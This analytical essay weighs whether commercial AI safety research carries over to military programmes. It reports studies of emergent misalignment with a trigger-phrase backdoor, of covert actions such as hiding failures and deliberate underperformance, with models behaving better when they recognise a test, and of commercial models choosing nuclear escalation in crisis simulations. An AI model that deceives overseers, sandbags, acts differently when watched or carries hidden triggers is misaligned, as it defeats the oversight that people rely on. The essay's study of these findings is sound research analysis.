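*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small amount of extra training can spoil a model's behaviour on subjects far removed from that training. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for computer code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

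On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as dangerous advice or proposals that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The retrained model's rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

The control experiments matter most for military use. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so its apparent purpose seems to matter. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The model then misbehaved on unrelated questions when the phrase appeared and seemed normal otherwise. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model as safe.

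If the training examples make a lawful purpose clear, intelligence reports and battlefield assessments may resemble the experiment's harmless control more than its insecure code. But a collection of real military records could include deception of colleagues, careless killing or concealed mistakes, and engineers might not notice these among millions of pages. The experiment gives engineers a strong reason to repeat every safety test after retraining, including tests on subjects that the new data does not cover, though it does not establish that military training makes models malicious.

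Later work makes the problem look easier to treat. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examined the internal activity of models that had gone wrong in this way and found patterns that corresponded to a "misaligned persona" and predicted the misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. A military could use the same remedy if someone with access to its copy of the model first noticed the fault.

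### Training against covert actions

A military that uses AI agents needs to know that they report to it honestly. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a method to train this. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines a covert action as one in which an AI deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, for example by hiding a failed task or doing badly in a test on purpose. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model a written set of principles against such behaviour and trained it to reason about them before it acted.

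The researchers then deliberately tested the model on 26 evaluations that differed from its training, covering more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is some of the best evidence that a safety property can carry over to new tasks.

However, the model's written reasoning often showed that it recognised the situation as a test. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests. If so, the rate of covert actions in ordinary use would be higher than 0.4%, by an unknown amount.

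This doubt is more serious for a crisis adviser than for a customer-service agent. An airline can compare test results with thousands of real conversations and discover that the tests were too optimistic, but the ministry has almost no real crises to compare with its exercises. An exercise may also look artificial, with invented countries and a tidy sequence of events, and a model could behave well in it for that reason alone.

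The definition of a covert action would also need revising. An assistant on a classified network must withhold information from users who lack clearance, so a rule against all withholding would be wrong. The developers could rewrite the principles to specify who is entitled to know what and keep the same training procedure, but they would have to measure the results again.

### Commercial models in simulated nuclear crises

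Three commercial models with ordinary safety training readily used nuclear weapons when asked to play national leaders in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London ran 21 of these simulations with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

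On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose both a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which were described in words without numbers or ranks. Occasionally, to imitate accidents, the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

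| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages match a count of 14 cases per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself, so 7% is a single case. Payne gives conflicting accounts of the two cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out war. According to the main text, the model chose lesser but still extreme actions, and the accident rule raised both to the maximum. Three footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice. If the main text is right, only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

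Across all the games, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level move.

The result most relevant to transfer is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of cases and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. A tester who had tried only open-ended crises would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious. The weights were identical in both conditions, so changing the input was enough to reverse the behaviour. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent.

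He acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the story. The instructions are another reason for caution. They gave the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant and unpredictable, and in at least one scenario they told the rising power that its opportunity might not return. A model that plays an aggressive leader in a game with a winner may be following instructions well, and might give more careful advice to a real minister who asked about the risks. No humans played the same games, so the study cannot show whether people would have been more restrained.

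An earlier study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Together, these studies give good reason to doubt that ordinary safety training makes a model restrained in a crisis. They are weaker evidence about how often an AI military adviser would recommend nuclear use, since that depends on its instructions and on the people who read its advice. Companies have since released newer models, which would need their own tests.

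### Methods that depend less on the task

A test procedure can still be useful for military systems when its earlier results no longer apply. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became less so when the games had a deadline. The procedure that revealed this change would work on any model that can read the scenarios, so a military laboratory could run it on a retrained copy with classified war plans and compare the results with the original ones.

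Interpretability has a similar advantage because it doesn't require researchers to guess every question that might provoke a bad answer. OpenAI researchers examined activity inside the model when they studied emergent misalignment. A laboratory with access to the weights could look for the same patterns of activity after military training. It would have to check that the patterns still meant the same thing, because retraining can change how a model represents a concept. Interpretability can't settle whether a proposed strike is lawful or wise. At best, it can reveal that the reasons a model gives for its answer differ from the process that produced it.

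Some robustness methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed one for software that classifies images. An engineer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label wins a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

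R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16, measured as the straight-line distance between two images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Engineers have to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

The proof does not depend on whether the image shows a cat or a tank. The method could therefore protect a drone's image classifier, even one that shares no weights with a commercial model. But the guarantee covers only small changes in pixel values. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method could guarantee a correct label for 49% of images against changes of size 0.5. An enemy who drapes a net over a tank or builds a decoy makes a much larger change. The guarantee also does not establish whether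 the original label was right or whether anyone should fire at the object.

Of these safety methods, limiting what a system can do depends least on how the system was trained. If the software around a model gives it no way to send a launch order, it can't send one, however it behaves. Engineers can use the same kind of restriction in an airline's refund system and in a command post, but it can't stop a person from acting on bad advice from the model.

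### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes how bad advice from a chatbot may have nearly caused a military clash. According to the article, in the spring of 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran, an analyst in US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write the findings up as a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the armed forces.

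Four sources told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship, according to the Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped produce it, and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The public evidence for the incident comes from CNN and its anonymous sources. Other reports, including *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026), relied on CNN. A defence official neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously. Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human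 extinction, which goes further than CNN's sources. A boarding might have caused a fight, and a fight might have grown into a nuclear war, but each step is uncertain.

CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The difference between commercial and internal tools may be small. A former senior official described the internal tools as largely commercial products "wearing lipstick", according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Another source said that such errors had happened before in the intelligence community.

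If CNN's account is right, this was a common fault. Chatbots often state false things with confidence, and companies have worked for years to reduce this. A more accurate commercial model could plausibly have helped, because reading a shipping document is close to civilian office work. The error became dangerous because of how the answer was used. The analyst turned the findings into a standard report, which removed the signs that readers should be careful, and readers treated it as normal intelligence.

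A safety method applied only to the chatbot would miss that second step. A label marking the assessment as AI-generated, with links to the original evidence, might have prompted the closer look before the aircraft took off. Companies already build tools that cite sources and label AI-generated text, and intelligence agencies could adapt them. But these tools would help only if analysts were required to keep the labels and someone checked the sources. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying the output.

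### Whether commercial evaluations weaken defence testing

Armed forces already use test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to decide whether a system is fit for its purpose. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, including its safety requirements. Validation checks that it does its job in its intended setting without unacceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that commercial safety evaluations are displacing these stricter procedures. If they are right, safety research on commercial AI can increase the risk from military programmes.

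The argument starts with risk thresholds. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, later helped to found modern risk analysis. He thought engineers in a democracy should measure a technology's risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers can design a system to meet such a limit and gather evidence that it does.

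Safety engineers express some of these limits as safety integrity levels. At level 1, the least strict, a safety function may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. At level 4, it may fail between 0.001% and 0.01% of those times. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.01%, as level 4 requires, therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A computer can easily run 30,000 chatbot queries, but the result means little unless the queries resemble those the system will meet in service.

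Although the 0.4% rate of covert actions in the Apollo Research and OpenAI experiment would fall within level 2 by that standard, the comparison would be misleading, because the researchers designed their tests to provoke covert actions and did not draw them from any military task. Khlaaf and Myers West object to using general evaluations to judge a model's fitness for a specific use. They point out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and that no regulator certifies vehicles in general. Similarly, they say, success at puzzles or generic tasks cannot show that a model is fit for choosing targets.

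They also object to how AI companies use engineering terms. In defence, a safety case must show that a system meets a risk threshold already set for a stated use. They criticise Google DeepMind's safety framework for using a safety case to set the threshold. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one, but AI companies use the term for probing a model until it produces harmful output. Officials who know the established meanings may believe that a model has passed more demanding tests than it has.

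Khlaaf and Myers West's main example of displacement is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose models. They say the task force evaluated general capabilities when it should have built on established defence practice. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", which published few details of its test methods. Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against their operational use.

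This shows that the Pentagon chose a looser approach and could use the companies' vocabulary to justify it, but not that the department would have applied strict TEVV if AI companies had never published a safety evaluation. Hegseth called for removing "blockers" in testing on the grounds that the military needs speed. A defence secretary who wants to skip tests for that reason doesn't need a company's safety case as an excuse. In the case of the Chinese ship, CNN's sources complained that no common standard existed, and did not mention a commercial evaluation replacing a military one.

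The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that TEVV as they describe it would miss some faults of general-purpose models. Researchers discovered the damage from training on insecure code by asking models odd questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. An engineer testing a model against the requirements for sorting intelligence reports would have no reason to ask such questions. Testing whether a model's summaries are accurate would also not necessarily reveal that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluations can be constructive when researchers combine them with systematic safety thinking. They object to using these evaluations as a substitute for TEVV, and the AI Now Institute's summary of their paper calls the evaluations a "weak substitute".

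Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This seems right for missile guidance, which no human could do. It is less convincing for analysing a ship's manifest, because the alternative is a human analyst who also makes mistakes. If a chatbot made half as many errors as the analyst, banning it could leave the armed forces worse informed. But error counts alone would not settle the question, because one chatbot used in many offices could repeat the same mistake in all of them at once, and readers might catch a colleague's errors more easily than a machine's.

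Commercial evaluations could inform military test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) without replacing it. A company could report that its model sometimes invents facts when documents are incomplete. Military testers could then measure how often that happens with real manifests, whether analysts notice, and whether the analysts' doubts appear in the final report. The testers would need a stated use and a maximum error rate to test against, and a chatbot that staff may use for almost any task has neither.

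## Whether a strategic programme would adopt safety methods

A safety method that works on military systems has no effect until someone in the programme decides to use it. That decision depends largely on the method's safety tax, which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) define in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* as the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. They credit the term to Paul Christiano.

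### The adoption rule

An actor that looks after its own interests adopts a method when

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the fall in the probability of a disaster, L is the actor's own loss if the disaster happens, and C is what the actor gives up.

Suppose a method cuts the risk of a disaster by 5 percentage points, and the actor would lose 100 units of value in the disaster. The actor's expected gain from the method is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. But the method also slows the actor down, which lowers its chance of winning a prize worth 200 units, such as a lasting military lead, by 3 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.03 × 200 = 6 units, so the actor rejects the method. If the whole world would lose 1,000 units in the disaster, the expected gain to everyone is 50 units, more than eight times the actor's expected loss.

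The actor can reach this decision without being ignorant or malicious. It bears a tenth of the harm and ignores the rest. It also counts very little harm to itself beyond losing the prize. A disaster would usually destroy the prize, so an actor with an even chance of winning 200 would lose 100 on average, which is its entire loss in this example. A government that also valued the harm to its own citizens at more than 20 would adopt the method.

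Small changes in the figures reverse the decision:

| Change | Gain to the actor | Cost to the actor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | Reject |
| The method costs 2 points of the chance to win | 5 | 4 | Adopt |
| The method cuts the risk by 7 points | 7 | 6 | Adopt |
| The actor counts a loss of 150 | 7.5 | 6 | Adopt |
| The method costs 2 points, but the prize is worth 400 | 5 | 8 | Reject |

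Safety researchers can make a method less burdensome or more effective, but they cannot control how much leaders expect to gain from victory or how much of the world's loss leaders take into account. If a rival's progress makes victory seem twice as valuable, leaders may reject a method they would have accepted last year. Hegseth's January memorandum put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment", which implies that he is very reluctant to accept delay.

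### Obedience and restraint

Armed forces have good reasons to want some kinds of safety. A commander needs weapons that obey, and an AI agent that misreads orders endangers its own side. Jensen and his co-authors allow for cases in which only safe systems perform well, such as self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Training that makes a military agent follow instructions more accurately may have no safety tax.

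Obedience is only part of safety, however. In a handbook on nuclear weapons, the US Department of Defense distinguishes reliability, which means that a weapon works as designed when someone uses it, from safety, which means that it never detonates unless the president orders it to, even in a fire or a plane crash. Similarly, an AI agent that carries out every valid order is reliable, but to be safe it also needs a way to stop when an order is forged, unlawful or based on a mistake.

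Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, explained to a Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (Feaver, 2017) that a nuclear arsenal must always be usable on a legitimate order, even after a devastating attack. Otherwise an enemy might try to destroy it by striking first. But nobody must ever be able to set off a weapon by accident or without authority. Feaver calls the conflict between these aims the always/never dilemma. Measures that help with one aim can harm the other. If officers far from the capital can launch by themselves, an enemy can't disarm the country by killing its leaders, but a confused officer could start a war.

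The dilemma explains why people who care about safety may still resist a safety device. A general may oppose a lock because he fears that the code will not get through in a war. That fear is part of C in the adoption rule, and it can be very large because he has in mind a war in which his country's survival depends on the weapon. An AI agent that halts whenever it detects something suspicious would raise the same fear, since an enemy could learn what triggers the halt and use it to stop the agent.

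### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best historical test of whether a strategic programme would adopt safety methods is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured American nuclear storage sites in Europe with Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. According to Burr (2014) of the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, Agnew recalled seeing German fighter-bombers that carried American nuclear weapons and were largely under their pilots' control. When he asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission, the sentry was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

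Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Sandia and Livermore, worked on coded locks as a better answer. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* notes that the Joint Committee claimed credit for the idea, but that Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, may have had it first, in 1957 or 1958. The armed services opposed the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough.

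President Kennedy overruled them in June 1962. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated that the work would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, was to pay for it, so the locks would reduce the services' readiness without reducing their funds.

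Wiesner also tried to reduce the loss of readiness. He judged that the locks would not make the weapons less reliable, and pointed out that commanders at any level could hold the codes. In an emergency, a headquarters could release the code to the American custodian in the field, restoring the previous state of readiness. This flexibility made the locks easier to accept, but it also let the services keep the locks while giving up most of the protection.

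Installation took much longer than Wiesner had estimated. In 1974, during a crisis between two NATO members, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in Europe still had no locks, and finishing the installation took another two years. Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) postponed a decision on that missile until the department had studied a feasibility report.

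### The dispute over the zeros

The Minuteman missiles did get a locking panel, but the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran them, may have made it useless. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that SAC set the code to eight zeros and that every launch crew knew it. He recalled a checklist on which crews had to confirm that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed he had ensured that the locks were installed, and said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him about the zeros.

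Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force denied the story, telling a congressional committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied with documents, including a 1973 technical manual that instructed crews to keep the panel's switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist in the same manual has no step for entering a different code, which suggests that crews would not have changed the switches for a launch either. Blair's strongest evidence is SAC's declassified history of 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it to crews with the launch order. SAC could remove the code only if it was there, so the documents support his main claim, that before 1977 a crew already had everything it needed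 to unlock its missiles. Blair says the Air Force also told Congress that during the 1970s crews had to receive a code before a launch, without mentioning that this procedure began only in 1977.

According to the same official history, SAC changed its mind because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crew members, who would then be on duty more often and would need to sleep during their shifts. This weakened the rule that two people must watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons, so SAC needed a technical barrier to replace it. The history suggests that SAC accepted a working lock once the lock allowed it to save on staff. Blair's earlier article gives the impression that his public warnings about terrorists caused the change, and they may have helped.

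A 2004 mailing-list post, *The secret code is 00000000*, defends SAC by arguing that engineers designed the locks to make captured weapons useless, and that capture was a much smaller danger in American silos than on foreign bases. This is a fair reason for fitting locks to the European weapons first. But the post goes too far in claiming that the locks had nothing to do with America's own officers. Wiesner's memo to Kennedy listed unauthorised use by American forces among the dangers such a lock could address.

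The adoption rule fits this history quite well. Commanders in Europe wanted to spread weapons across more bases without losing control of them, and the locks let them do that. For SAC, locks in the silos at first meant only a possible delay, but later they also brought a saving.

Other nuclear safety measures met similar resistance. In the 1980s, Burr writes, experts wanted the W-88 warhead for submarine missiles to contain an explosive that was less likely to go off in an accident. The Navy refused because the explosive was heavier and would have reduced each missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

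The locks are evidence about whether strategic programmes adopt safety methods, not about whether commercial methods transfer to those programmes, because engineers built the locks for nuclear weapons from the start. The locks also did a simple job that anyone could check, but most AI safety methods are less certain to work, which lowers the expected gain from using them. However, engineers can update software in days, while fitting the locks meant working on thousands of warheads.

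### Why secrecy slows adoption

Leaders decide based on the risk they know about. If a method would cut the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points but they believe it would cut it by only 1, the gain in the worked example falls from 5 to 1, and no plausible reduction in cost makes up the difference.

Secrecy can cause such errors even at the top. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, concluded that presidents and defence secretaries often did not know how numerous and serious the dangers were. Insiders who tried to correct this met resistance. In the early 1970s two Sandia scientists, Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, studied what fire could do to nuclear weapons. They showed officials circuit boards burned in real incidents and warned that heat could arm a weapon. According to a former colleague whom Burr cites, military officials answered that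 there was "enough safety", and people were indignant that the laboratories had exposed their own faults. The warning took years to change how the armed forces deployed the weapons.

When a military AI model fails on a classified network, no independent group can show that a known method would have prevented the failure. Commercial companies also hide embarrassing faults, but their millions of customers can publish what goes wrong.

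The nuclear programme had critics with access to its secrets. Sandia's scientists did not report to the generals, and members of the Joint Committee could visit the bases. Feaver credits congressional advocates with pressing for the locks. Companies that supply military AI could play a similar role if their staff were cleared to examine failures, but a supplier that embarrasses its customer may lose the contract.

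Even an order from the top may not ensure that staff use safety methods. Feaver warns of a "paradox of control": the more tightly leaders restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to invent work-arounds that the leaders don't know about. The all-zero launch codes are an example, if Blair is right. With AI, the work-around can be as simple as opening another program, as the anonymous Pentagon official did when he or she used a paid Claude subscription for government work at home. A strict safeguard on the approved model doesn't cover work that staff do with other tools, and the burden it adds can drive them to those tools.

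The nuclear record also gives some reason for optimism. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, notes that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident or without authority, despite numerous accidents and close calls. Nobody knows how much of this is due to safety devices rather than luck. But the US Air Force, which resisted the locks, now advertises its safeguards. In *The myth of the big red button*, it explains that launch codes come from outside the missile crews and says that the system has no single point of failure.

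### The argument from uneven adoption

If only some developers adopt safety methods, the research behind those methods might do harm. An argument from 2026 claims that safety research without regulation can raise the total risk, because cautious developers use it and fall behind. It has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI also improve their AI faster.
2. Cautious developers, who apply stricter safety standards, progress more slowly than reckless ones.
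3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and regulation, cautious developers adopt more of the methods that safety researchers produce.

One argument is that each new safeguard slows the cautious developers, so the reckless ones take the lead, which then grows by itself. The argument is about companies, but it matters for strategic programmes because the armed forces buy from those companies. A military that wants the fastest model will tend to choose a developer that skipped safety tests.

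The first premise is plausible, since a leading company attracts more investment and can use its own models for research. But so far the leading companies have stayed close together despite their different attitudes to safety, as is conceded in the argument itself. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work from Claude to competing models within months. Companies that fall behind can also copy published ideas and hire staff from the leaders. A small delay matters a great deal only if leads compound, and there is little sign yet that they do.

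The second premise is too strong as a general claim. Some methods take a lot of time or money, such as months of testing before a release. Others take little of either or improve the product, and a serious failure can delay a company for longer than the test that would have prevented it. A developer that was already cautious may even speed up when researchers give it a way to take the same precautions with less time or money.

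The third premise is close to true by definition, but it leaves open how much more dangerous the reckless developers are, and the conclusion depends on that. Suppose that two developers each have an even chance of winning a race and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The cautious one would do so with a probability of 10% and the reckless one with 20%, so the total risk is 15%. A new method then halves the cautious developer's risk to 5%, and the reckless developer ignores it. If x is the cautious developer's new chance of winning, the total risk in per cent is

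5x + 20(1 − x) = 20 − 15x.

This exceeds 15 only if x falls below one third, so the method does more harm than good only if it lowers the cautious developer's chance of winning by more than about 17 points. If the method reduces the risk only from 10% to 9%, a loss of about 5 points is enough. The argument is therefore strongest against slow, expensive safeguards that add little safety.

The history of the locks supports the fourth premise, since the services resisted them until a president gave an order. Under the adoption rule, however, reckless developers reject only the methods whose burden outweighs the benefit to them. In the example at the start of this section, an actor that refused a method with a 3-point penalty accepted it when the penalty fell to 2. Researchers can therefore narrow the gap between cautious and reckless developers by making a safeguard light enough for everyone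 to adopt, but they may widen it if they prove that developers need more safeguards without reducing the burden of any.

Supporters of the argument conclude that more money and people should go into policy work and lobbying. That is reasonable if regulation is the main thing missing, but it doesn't justify stopping safety research, because a regulator needs methods that work before it can require them.

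### Prices and subsidies

A government or a wealthy funder could try to reduce the safety tax with money, for instance by making computing power cheaper for developers. Jensen and his co-authors modelled this. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster, s, depend on both choices:

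s = A Xₛᵅ p⁻ᶿ, where p = B Xₚᵝ.

Here p is performance, and Xₛ and Xₚ are the computing power that the developer uses for safety and for performance. A and B measure how productive each use is, and α and β measure how quickly each use brings results. The most important term is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a large safety tax, and a θ of zero or below means little or none.

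If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, s changes by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 2, the factor is about 0.71, so the odds of avoiding a disaster get worse. With θ at 0.5, the factor is about 1.19, so the odds improve. When the developers are identical, more expensive computing power therefore makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is when increasing both kinds of spending together worsens the odds.

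A very large subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes, because competitors can no longer keep up and that developer can be careful without losing. This result is hard to apply to rival states because it assumes that the competitor's price stays fixed, while a real government would probably answer a rival's subsidy with one of its own. It also assumes that the leader wants only to win, rather than also wanting more powerful AI as soon as possible.

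In the model, giving a smaller subsidy to the cautious developer often makes things worse when that developer is only somewhat more cautious than its competitor. The competitor cuts corners to catch up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for it. Helping the cautious developer works more reliably if the competitor thinks that safety takes almost no effort and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If the cautious developer is cautious because it expects a greater loss from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious one, because the cautious developer won't sacrifice as much safety to compete.

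These results come from solving the model by computer for many sets of values, and the paper describes them as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs. In the model, computing power is the only input, and no evidence from real developers supports the results. They are mainly useful for showing that a subsidy that looks sensible can have the opposite of its intended effect.

Conditional payments look more promising. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen judges that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a general change in prices. In the worked example, the actor rejects the method because it costs 6 and the actor gains only 5 from it, so any payment above 1 would persuade the actor to adopt it, and the world would gain 50. A legislature can do something similar for its own armed forces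 by paying for a safety method from a separate budget, as Kennedy planned to do for the locks. But if the generals believe that the method could make them lose a war, covering its financial cost would not be enough. The payment would have to match what they think winning is worth.

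## Whether safer methods lead competitors to take more risk

A military programme that adopts a safety method may carry on as before, at lower risk. But its leaders may instead decide that the method makes it acceptable to do something more dangerous, such as letting an AI agent act without human approval. This response, called risk compensation, can reduce or cancel the method's benefit or, under some conditions, leave everyone in more danger than before.

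### Seat belts and the usual size of the effect

Seat belts are the standard example of a safety measure that may lead people to take more risk. According to *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of AI agents that reviews this research, Peltzman found in 1975 that seat-belt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, which offset part of the protection. Hagel and Meeuwisse found a similar association in 2004 between compulsory helmets and rougher play in youth ice hockey. Neither association proves that the equipment changed the behaviour.

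As an invented example of a partial offset, suppose a seat belt cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 40%, but drivers who wear one crash 20% more often. The driver's risk of death is then 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 of what it was, a fall of 28% instead of 40%. Crashes would have to become two thirds more frequent to cancel the driver's benefit. Pedestrians, however, get no protection from the belt and face 20% more crashes.

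Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying competition over AI, judges that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology but does not eliminate it. The group gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples but no figures. According to Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people keep to a target level of risk, so they respond to any gain in safety by taking more risk until the gain is gone.

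If officials behaved as Wilde's theory predicts, they would respond to safer methods by building more dangerous systems until the risk returned to its old level. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn only that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, as does *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). People who tolerate a risk do not necessarily aim for it, and Peltzman's drivers gave up only part of their protection.

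The direct argument for commercial safety research can therefore hold even if programmes respond to safer methods by taking more risk, as long as the added risk is smaller than the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation gives three reasons to expect this response to offset more of the gain with AI than with seat belts: developers compete, a disaster would hurt outsiders, and there is little regulation. Drivers, by contrast, are not usually competing to arrive first.

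### The safety-performance tradeoff model

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) opens with a hypothetical scenario in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every relevant company and government learns the method. Several years later, the systems in use are just as risky as before. The app's model, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, shows how this could happen.

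It starts with a curve that shows the greatest safety a developer can achieve at each level of performance. The curve slopes downwards because a more capable system is harder to make safe. Each competitor chooses a point on the curve. Higher performance brings a larger reward if nothing goes wrong, but makes a disaster more likely. Investors face a similar choice between safe assets with low returns and risky ones with high returns.

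A safety discovery raises the curve. If developers keep building systems with the same performance, those systems are now safer, which is the direct effect. But developers also find that each extra unit of performance now costs them less safety, so they move along the new curve towards more capable and riskier systems. The total change is therefore

change in safety = direct effect − offset.

Competition leads developers to offset more of the benefit of safer methods by taking extra risk, because a developer that doesn't advance when its rivals do is more likely to lose the race. According to Modeling Cooperation, this extra risk can cancel the entire benefit.

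Developers stop trading safety gains for more performance once they reach the performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. They then use further safety discoveries only to make their systems safer. Small discoveries may therefore have no safety benefit until safety becomes cheap enough for developers to reach the boundary, but every discovery after that helps.

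### A worked example with one actor

A much simpler version with a single actor shows why the size of a discovery matters. It is an illustration, not the published model, and it leaves out competition altogether. The actor chooses a performance level x, which can't exceed 2. It avoids a disaster with probability e^(−kx), where k measures how quickly safety falls as performance rises. It gains x if it avoids a disaster and loses D if it doesn't. Its expected payoff is

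e^(−kx) × x − (1 − e^(−kx)) × D = e^(−kx)(x + D) − D.

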